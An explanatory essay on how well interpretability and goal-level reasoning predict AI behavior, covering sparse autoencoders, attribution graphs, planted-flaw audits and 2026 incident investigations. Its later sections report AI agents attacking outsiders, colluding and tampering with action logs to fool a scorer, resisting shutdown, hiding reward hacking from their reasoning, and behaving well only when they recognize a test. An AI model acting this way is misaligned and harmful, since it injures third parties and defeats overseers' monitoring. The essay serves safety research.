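Engineers can use the ideal gas law safely because they know what it omits. The omitted terms, an²/V² and nb, matter more as the gas gets denser, so an engineer can work out in advance whether to include them. Someone who knew only that the law had passed every test at ordinary pressure would have no warning that it fails at high pressure. Researchers studying a large neural network are closer to that person's position. They can measure how much their explanation leaves out, but they usually don't know what the missing part does.

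### Why 99.9% agreement is not enough

Suppose we have an explanation that we can run like a program, and it gives the same output as the model on 99.9% of inputs. Suppose also that it never predicts a dangerous output. Every dangerous output is then a disagreement between the two, so

P(dangerous output) ≤ P(disagreement) = 0.001

Suppose an explanation predicts that a model will never produce a dangerous output, and it agrees with the model in 99.9% of uses. This guarantees only that dangerous outputs occur at most once in 1,000 uses, while the failure a developer worries about may occur once in 100,000. In a million uses, the explanation would be wrong about 1,000 outputs, including all ten dangerous ones. Improving the agreement to 99.99% might remove 900 harmless disagreements and leave those ten. Even at 99.999%, the ten remaining disagreements could be the ten dangerous outputs.

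Such a high level of agreement would also be hard to confirm. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a disagreement to show that the explanation and the model agree at least 99.999% of the time. But running the model that many times would also give the developer a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 uses. For rare failures, then, measuring average agreement is no better than testing the model directly. To do better, the developer needs to know which kinds of input make the explanation unreliable, as engineers know which conditions make the gas law inaccurate.

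An explanation that people could run alongside the model would also help them find dangerous cases. If the two disagreed in 1,000 of a million uses, and those included all 10 dangerous ones, someone checking only the disagreements would find one dangerous case in every 100, compared with one in every 100,000 if they checked all uses. Nobody yet has an explanation of this kind for a large language model.

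### How much of the activations researchers can account for

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful units. They commonly use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called *features*, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features. One feature might be active mainly in text about Texas. Researchers usually grade an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the activations it reproduces.

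An explanation's score depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested an autoencoder with 16 million features by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. But zeros damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction still scores high. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

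Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger distortion. Some models produce a few enormous activation values, which put nearly all the variance in one direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. Then

unexplained overall = w × unexplained in that direction + (1 − w) × unexplained elsewhere

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.89% of the variance (w ≈ 0.9989), and the autoencoders reproduced it almost perfectly. They left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder is only about 0.11% of the total, so their overall score was still 99.96%.

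The features were also unstable. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 several times with different random starting values. On average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training made the important features much more consistent. It also cut the unexplained share of the remaining variance in Qwen-2.5-7B by about a third, to roughly 22%.

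To trace a calculation, researchers must explain how one set of activations produces the next. For this they use *transcoders*, which approximate what a block of neurons does with its input. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on Qwen3-8B. The best design left 27% of the variance unexplained on average, and around 40% in some middle layers.

Larger dictionaries reduce these errors, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes that one part of the error stays roughly constant as autoencoders grow. It is also unclear how much error is acceptable. An unexplained quarter of the variance might be noise that has no effect on the output, or it might include the only sign of a rare and dangerous behavior.

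### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a *replacement model*, which uses transcoders to replace the original model's neurons with readable features. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time on prompts where the original's most likely token was correct but its confidence was below 80%.

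To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections to their replacement model that make up the difference between it and the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so the method doesn't explain why the model draws on one word rather than another. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections come from the original. The researchers compare the corrected version to an approximation of a curve near one point. The usual formula for a pendulum's period is a similar approximation, accurate only for small swings.

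An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model's features influence one another and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones in Haiku itself, and it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account was true but incomplete.

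Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Later work often grades a graph with two scores, both defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). *Completeness* is the share of the influence on each step that comes from features or input tokens rather than from corrections, with steps weighted by how much they matter to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of complete routes from input to output that pass only through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Because small gaps compound along a route, features that account for 95% of the influence at each of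 four steps account for only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the whole route.

Neither score measures how well someone could forecast the model's behavior on a new prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks down a network's weights rather than its activations, explains that an attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that connects them. Nobody can therefore calculate an output from the graph alone. Most successful explanations also concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out, while an AI agent's mistakes may build up over hundreds of steps.

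### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To simplify these models, they compressed the lists of numbers that determine where an attention head attends, keeping only the combinations that varied most across 1,000 training strings.

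The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, even with as few as four combinations. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Someone who relied on the simplified network would have expected failures that didn't occur. The answers probably differed because the strongest combinations recorded coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. These were enough for the shorter, familiar strings, but new strings required finer distinctions that accounted for little of the variance. A simplified network can therefore explain a high share of the variance and still lack distinctions the original needs in new cases.

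Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head draw only on the position it attended to most. This worked well on new arrangements of brackets, but when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right only about 75% of the time. A forecaster therefore can't correct for simplification by always expecting the real network to do a little worse than the simplified one, or always a little better.

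The researchers found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. After they simplified one attention head that helps copy earlier words, the network's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change of input exposes what a simplification leaves out. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger errors.

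### Testing the developer's understanding

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2023 that safety evaluations should examine how well developers understand their model, as well as how it behaves. Behavioral tests are weakest against a model that is trying to pass them. In an example from Paul Christiano, a model could behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are unknown. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who don't know them can't include them in a test. Developers who understood the model might find this trigger without setting it off.

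Hubinger wanted the required level of understanding to rise with a model's capabilities, but didn't know how to measure understanding. One possible test is to have developers predict how the model will behave on new tasks. They could do well without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching it, even if they didn't understand that one either. In *causal scrubbing*, researchers replace the activations that are irrelevant according to their explanation and check that the behavior stays the same. The useless explanation that the whole model matters would pass, because it leaves nothing to replace. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have tried to prevent this by penalizing larger explanations. They also let an adversary look for supposedly irrelevant parts that change the output.

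Hubinger accepts a further objection, that a narrow test of understanding has the same weakness as a narrow test of behavior. If developers only have to show that their explanation is right on average over one set of inputs, that explanation may still be wrong about the rare input that matters, as in the 99.9% example. Hubinger therefore wants tests of the worst case. The proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, but only for tiny networks.

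Hubinger also considered a more modest standard that would require developers to explain failures after they happen. It would be easier to apply, but an explanation fitted to a known failure may be wrong. To test the explanation, a regulator could also ask developers to use it to predict which other prompts cause the same failure, and then run those prompts.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

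Researchers can test inspection methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test with a model that had a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Three of the four teams found the goal. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

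This result doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams and one flaw are also too few to estimate a success rate.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model's mechanism, this time knowing what to look for. To their surprise, features for the reward models' biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when no bias was relevant. They suppressed these features and measured how often the model showed three of the behaviors:

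| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

Training had never directly rewarded the rhymes or the advice about 911. A general mechanism that is active in every conversation helps explain why the model showed these behaviors anyway, and is a reason to expect others like them. But when the model suggested chocolate for soup, most of the influence came from separate routes that didn't involve this mechanism.

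A successful audit shows that there is a problem, but an audit that finds nothing may prove little. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and our method would detect such a goal 30% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

If the method detected 95% of hidden goals, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would justify only a "very modest update" toward thinking a model is safe. Planted flaws can help estimate the detection rate, but only if they are as hard to find as the flaws that training produces by accident.

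### What internal evidence has added to safety assessments

Developers already use such methods before releasing models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind researchers, describes one case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%.

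This is a clear example of internal evidence correcting a misleading record. It doesn't show that the model misbehaves 8% of the time in ordinary use, because the change only partly stopped the model from recognizing tests, and altering activations may itself cause some misbehavior.

Anthropic used a tool on Claude Opus 4.6 that describes its activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build such a tool by training one language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations, rewarding the pair when the result resembles the original. The descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations but sometimes include false details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom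 the passage doesn't mention. The researchers therefore trust general themes, and claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, more than single details.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded, from weak clues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose answers had not been translated. The descriptions didn't need to be fully accurate to be useful, because the faulty data independently confirmed the problem. In a separate test on the model with the planted goal, AI agents with the tool found the cause more often than agents without it, and some succeeded without the training data.

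Correcting a model's behavior is harder than finding features associated with it. In 2026, Anthropic examined cases in which Claude Mythos Preview had tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was using. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it to recognize the danger and hold back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that even a mechanism confirmed by intervention may not allow reliable control, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

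### Whether to aim for complete explanations

Experience of this kind has divided the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarizes him as thinking the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". The team now picks a practical problem, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods first.

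Its main evidence comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error but couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more by testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built on an autoencoder's features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't. The simple subtraction used on Sonnet 4.5 also worked at least as well as autoencoders. The team also studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it, and told it that shutdown took priority over its task. The model then always complied, and the team didn't need to examine its activations.

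The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and accepts that some researchers should continue more ambitious work. Critics of the change replied that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. Others answered that most progress comes from small practical steps.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already criticized the ambitious project in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend studying large-scale patterns in activations instead of building up from small parts. The measurements above fit their argument but can't show that better methods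 will fail. The comparison with weather is also limited, because meteorologists forecast storms from physical laws, using computers to do calculations no person could follow. The Alignment Research Center likewise wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can read them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for continuing this research in an April 2025 essay. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his warning from the essay that people's lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Such a scan wouldn't require a complete explanation of the model, but it would need a high detection rate, which current methods have not shown.

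Even accurate evidence from inside a model might not persuade decision-makers. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that people won't take expensive action, such as withdrawing a model, on internal evidence alone. Suppose a detector indicates that an AI's proposed action is a deliberate attempt to cause harm, but nobody can see how the action would cause harm. Greenblatt expects most decision-makers to remain unconvinced, even if the detector has strong scientific support.

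This argument is about persuasion, and the detector could still be right. Greenblatt thinks internal evidence could prompt a company's staff to take more precautions, or trigger commitments the company had made in advance. It could also lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. They would have to avoid searching too hard, since enough pressure might make any model look misaligned. Similarly, with the language problem in Opus 4.6, an internal clue led researchers to mistranslated training data, which anyone could check without trusting the tool that led them there.

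## Predicting a system from its goals and beliefs

People use goals and beliefs to predict one another's actions every day, without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If a friend wants to catch the 8:15 train and believes it leaves from platform 2, we expect the friend to be on platform 2 just before 8:15. If the station announces a change to platform 5, we expect the friend to go there instead, even if the friend has never used that platform. The same approach works on some machines, and people often use it on AI models.

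### Three stances toward a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system in the 1971 paper *Intentional Systems* and, at greater length, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to the system's physical state. From the *design stance*, we rely on what its parts are for and assume they work properly. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring from how they set it, without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. From the *intentional stance*, we work out which goals and beliefs the system should have in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would best achieve those goals if the beliefs were true.

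Dennett's main example is a chess computer. Someone could in principle predict its next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, but this would take longer than a lifetime. Following the program's instructions by hand would take less work, though still far too much if the program examines millions of positions. An opponent instead assumes that the computer is trying to win and looks for its best move. If only one legal move saves the computer's queen, the opponent can predict that move in seconds.

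A prediction from the design stance assumes that the computer's parts work, so it fails if one is broken. The intentional stance is a further shortcut that also assumes the program plays well, so its predictions can fail even when every part works. When the computer makes a move its opponent can't explain, the opponent has to examine the program or the circuits to find out why.

Describing a circuit in a neural network gives an explanation from the design stance. This stance is much harder to take toward a network than toward an alarm clock, because researchers have to discover what the network's parts are for.

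### Patterns that are invisible in the details

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that goal-level explanations can capture regularities that someone who traces every part would miss. On this view, a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item. Take a picture of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, and suppose that a printer has flipped a fraction p of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If we describe the bars first, the exceptions take only about

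900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. That is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it is 900 and the pattern is gone. An imperfect pattern can therefore still be worth using, and Dennett thought that goals and beliefs are patterns of this kind.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The rule is simple, but people can build a computer out of these cells, including one that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but only with an enormous calculation. An observer who recognizes that the cells are playing chess could predict the next move with almost no work by looking for a good one, though this prediction will sometimes be wrong.

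Developers who have a network's weights are like the observer who knows the rule, and they can run the model to learn how it will answer a particular prompt. They need another method when they can't specify the prompt, as when they forecast that the model "will look for another way to pass the test" across thousands of situations that nobody has yet written down.

### Competence and stable goals

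Knowing a system's goals often helps more in predicting where it will end up than how it will get there. A weak chess player can't reliably predict a leading program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the weak player can confidently predict a loss, even from an opening nobody has played before. The outcome stays the same because a competent system changes its methods when conditions change.

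Predicting a system from its goals and beliefs works only if the system is competent in the new case. Someone who thinks GPT-2 small is "trying to name the person who receives the drink" will predict its usual answers well, but will not expect the errors that Wang and colleagues predicted from its circuit for sentences that mention that person twice. Knowing the mechanism is usually a better way to predict where the system will stop being competent.

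The goal also has to stay the same for the prediction to hold. A chess program may have a setting that lets children win, and a forecast based on its tournament games will fail when someone turns this setting on. This problem is more common with language models, because a prompt can give the same model a very different role.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behavior alone can't separate a system's competence from its goals. Suppose a program loses every game. It may be trying to win and choosing the worst moves, or trying to lose and choosing the best moves for losing. It may also have no goal and follow a fixed list of moves. All three accounts fit the games exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem, so a forecaster needs some independent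 assumption about how competent the system is.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Many goals can fit the same behavior, even if we know a system is competent. The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on about 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the far right.

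The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had required the same actions. This is Goodman's problem applied to goals instead of colors. Putting the coin in a random place in a small percentage of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

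The experiment is a reason not to assume that a system has the goal its designers rewarded. Anyone who had thought the agent's goal was to go right would have predicted its behavior on the new levels well, so the experiment isn't evidence against goal-level prediction in general. The agent also kept its skill when it pursued the wrong goal. A more capable system that did this could do much more damage than one that stopped working.

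Looking inside an agent might help identify its goal. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues found parts of a CoinRun agent that responded to coins and to particular hazards. When they edited the network so that it couldn't detect one kind of hazard, that hazard made it fail much more often. A similar edit could make an agent blind to coins. If the agent still ran right on familiar levels, it probably didn't need the coin to choose its direction, though it might have been using both the coin and the direction before the edit.

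### Goals that call for the same behavior in tests

The CoinRun researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a case where developers may have no such test. One model seeks reward, and may respond to penalties for bad behavior by trying harder to avoid them. Another has a long-term aim in the world and wants its developers to deploy it widely. It would do whatever made it look good in every test, so Christiano thinks it "might actually look more aligned" than the reward-seeker. Further training would then reinforce this behavior and might make the model smarter without correcting its aim.

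A clean test record could even be evidence for a hidden aim. Suppose a well-intentioned model fails 1% of tests by mistake, while a model with a hidden aim is more careful and fails 0.1%. The chance of passing all of 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for the well-intentioned model and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, for the other. A perfect record therefore favors the hidden aim by about 2.5 to 1. If we had thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against a hidden aim, they would now be about 400 to 1 against.

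These numbers are invented, and Christiano's argument doesn't show that any current model has such an aim. The two models would behave differently if they had a real chance to escape human control, but developers can't safely offer one, and a capable model might recognize a fake one.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Some researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it has a particular goal. For a single choice, they predict that it will take action a with a probability proportional to

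exp(βU(a))

where U(a) is how well the action serves the goal. If β is zero, the system chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best action. The score is the average log probability of the system's actual choices under the best-fitting β, minus what random guessing would give.

For example, suppose a path forks and an agent takes the branch with the coin nine times out of ten. The best-fitting model gives that branch a 90% probability, so the score is

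0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37

An agent that always went for the coin would score 0.69, and one that ignored it would score zero. But if the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "go right" score the same. So the measure can show that a goal helps predict the observed choices, but not which of several equally useful goals will predict new ones.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested the competence assumption on language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measured each model's ability on separate parts of a task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, then checked whether it fully used those abilities when it had to combine them to achieve a goal. Most models did not, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. Someone who knew a model's abilities and assumed full effort would have expected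 too much of it. These were 2025 models, though, and some agents in 2026 have pursued their goals far more persistently.

### Asking a model what it would do

An easier way to look for a model's goals is to ask about them. Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to judge an action or choose what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model will act. On their definition, which is close to Dennett's, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict its behavior. They object that questionnaires may not identify such goals.

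In one example, a model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. A real agent in that position might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and one email that mentions an update. It would have to notice that the email matters, work out what it could do, and act through software tools over many steps. It wouldn't be surprising if the agent acted differently from how the model answered, because almost everything about the problem is different. Some questions are also so easy that a good answer shows little, such as whether a babysitter should keep a child safe or expose it to something lethal.

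Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people how outgoing they are, and they check the answers against people's behavior. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that tests of language models need the same kind of check. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it is still unclear how well answers carry over to agents. They also exclude methods that examine a model's internals, and they don't expect their main objections to apply to those methods.

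### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is often more informative than their answers to hypothetical questions. *CoT Monitoring* describes tests at OpenAI in which GPT-4o checked another model's work for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers did not intend. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The reasoning often contained an explicit plan to get around the task.

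Training can weaken this link. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4% is about four times 11.2%. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning,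 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

Misleading reasoning can also arise without a penalty of this kind. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the problem. This happened when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A forecaster who uses written reasoning therefore needs to know how the model was trained, and should check a sample of the reasoning against what the model did.

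### Testing a belief by changing it

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target but a real internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

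The model's reasoning described the maintainer as a "persona", part of the simulation. This suggests that the model attacked because it believed nobody real would be affected. If so, correcting that belief should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident offline, using another AI model to simulate the results of each action. They started just before the model submitted the code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier work, so they could edit the summary and let the model continue. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays for each number of additions they tried.

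The additions did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every replay, so by the rule of three its attack rate in that situation was probably above 88%. But the additions did change its answers when the researchers stopped to ask it about the situation. After about four, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in only three of 25 replays. The model had therefore not been ignoring the summary when facts about the maintainer failed to change its behavior. The same kind of test had supported the explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was confused, but here it counted against the explanation based on belief.

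Järviniemi and colleagues propose instead that Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It used bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on.

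This hypothesis fits the evidence better than an honest mistake does, but the researchers formed it after seeing much of the behavior. They also had no access to the details of the model's training, which they suspect favored finishing tasks over reaching true conclusions.

The replays are also direct evidence that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it does. With enough added information, all seven models in the main comparison answered that attacking would harm a real person. Mythos 5 always attacked anyway, Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and the other five often did. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

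### Reasons for stopping

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they classified the reasons it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
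| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have equally clean records, but their reasons for not attacking support different forecasts. If attacks became easier, we should expect GPT-5.5 to attempt them more often and Opus 5.5 to change less. We could not have inferred this difference from a count of attacks. Nobody has yet reported testing the forecast by removing the obstacles to an attack, and the classification of reasons was only approximate.

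Awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, often suspected that the exercise was a test of alignment and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently in a real exercise. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterward. Christiano's statement that AI systems are "already fully aware" of being evaluated is therefore too strong for this model, at least judging by its written reasoning.

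### Inferring the motives of 700 agents

Investigators of another incident in July 2026 had to infer goals from a much larger record. OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit specified weaknesses in software, which they had to prove by retrieving a secret code. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

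METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had found a way to generate the secret codes without doing the tasks, many of which were impossible. But they believed the scoring program would also check how each agent had obtained its code, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to fool this check.

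As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit the codes and stop. Their false belief that there was a check explains why they went on to attack another company. It also suggests that agents who knew the scorer looked only at the code would have much less reason to attack, which researchers could test.

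The agents' goals are less clear than this belief. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be odd if each cared only about its own score. METR attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. But one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, so they may have treated requests as instructions. Some of the agents that took risks also believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Testing agents with a good chance of passing would better show whether they would sacrifice their own scores, but METR had no access to the main model for experiments.

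METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' motives may therefore look more reasonable in the analysis than they were. However, many agents tried to alter the records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning. This suggests they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, which is some reason to trust it as evidence.

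### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A goal-level explanation and a mechanistic one can both be true of the same system, such as a chess computer. They conflict only when they predict different behavior in the same case. The mechanistic explanation is then usually more reliable if researchers have tested it in similar conditions. If researchers understand only part of the mechanism, a well-tested account of the system's goals may predict its behavior better.

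Goal-level explanations can be useful even if no part of the system corresponds to the goal. In an example of Dennett's from the 1970s, a programmer says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps people predict the program's moves, but nothing in the code represents this idea. The tendency results from many rules about other things. So if researchers search a network for a goal and don't find it, they haven't shown that the goal is useless for prediction. The search would matter more on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter view that beliefs are internal representations that cause behavior.

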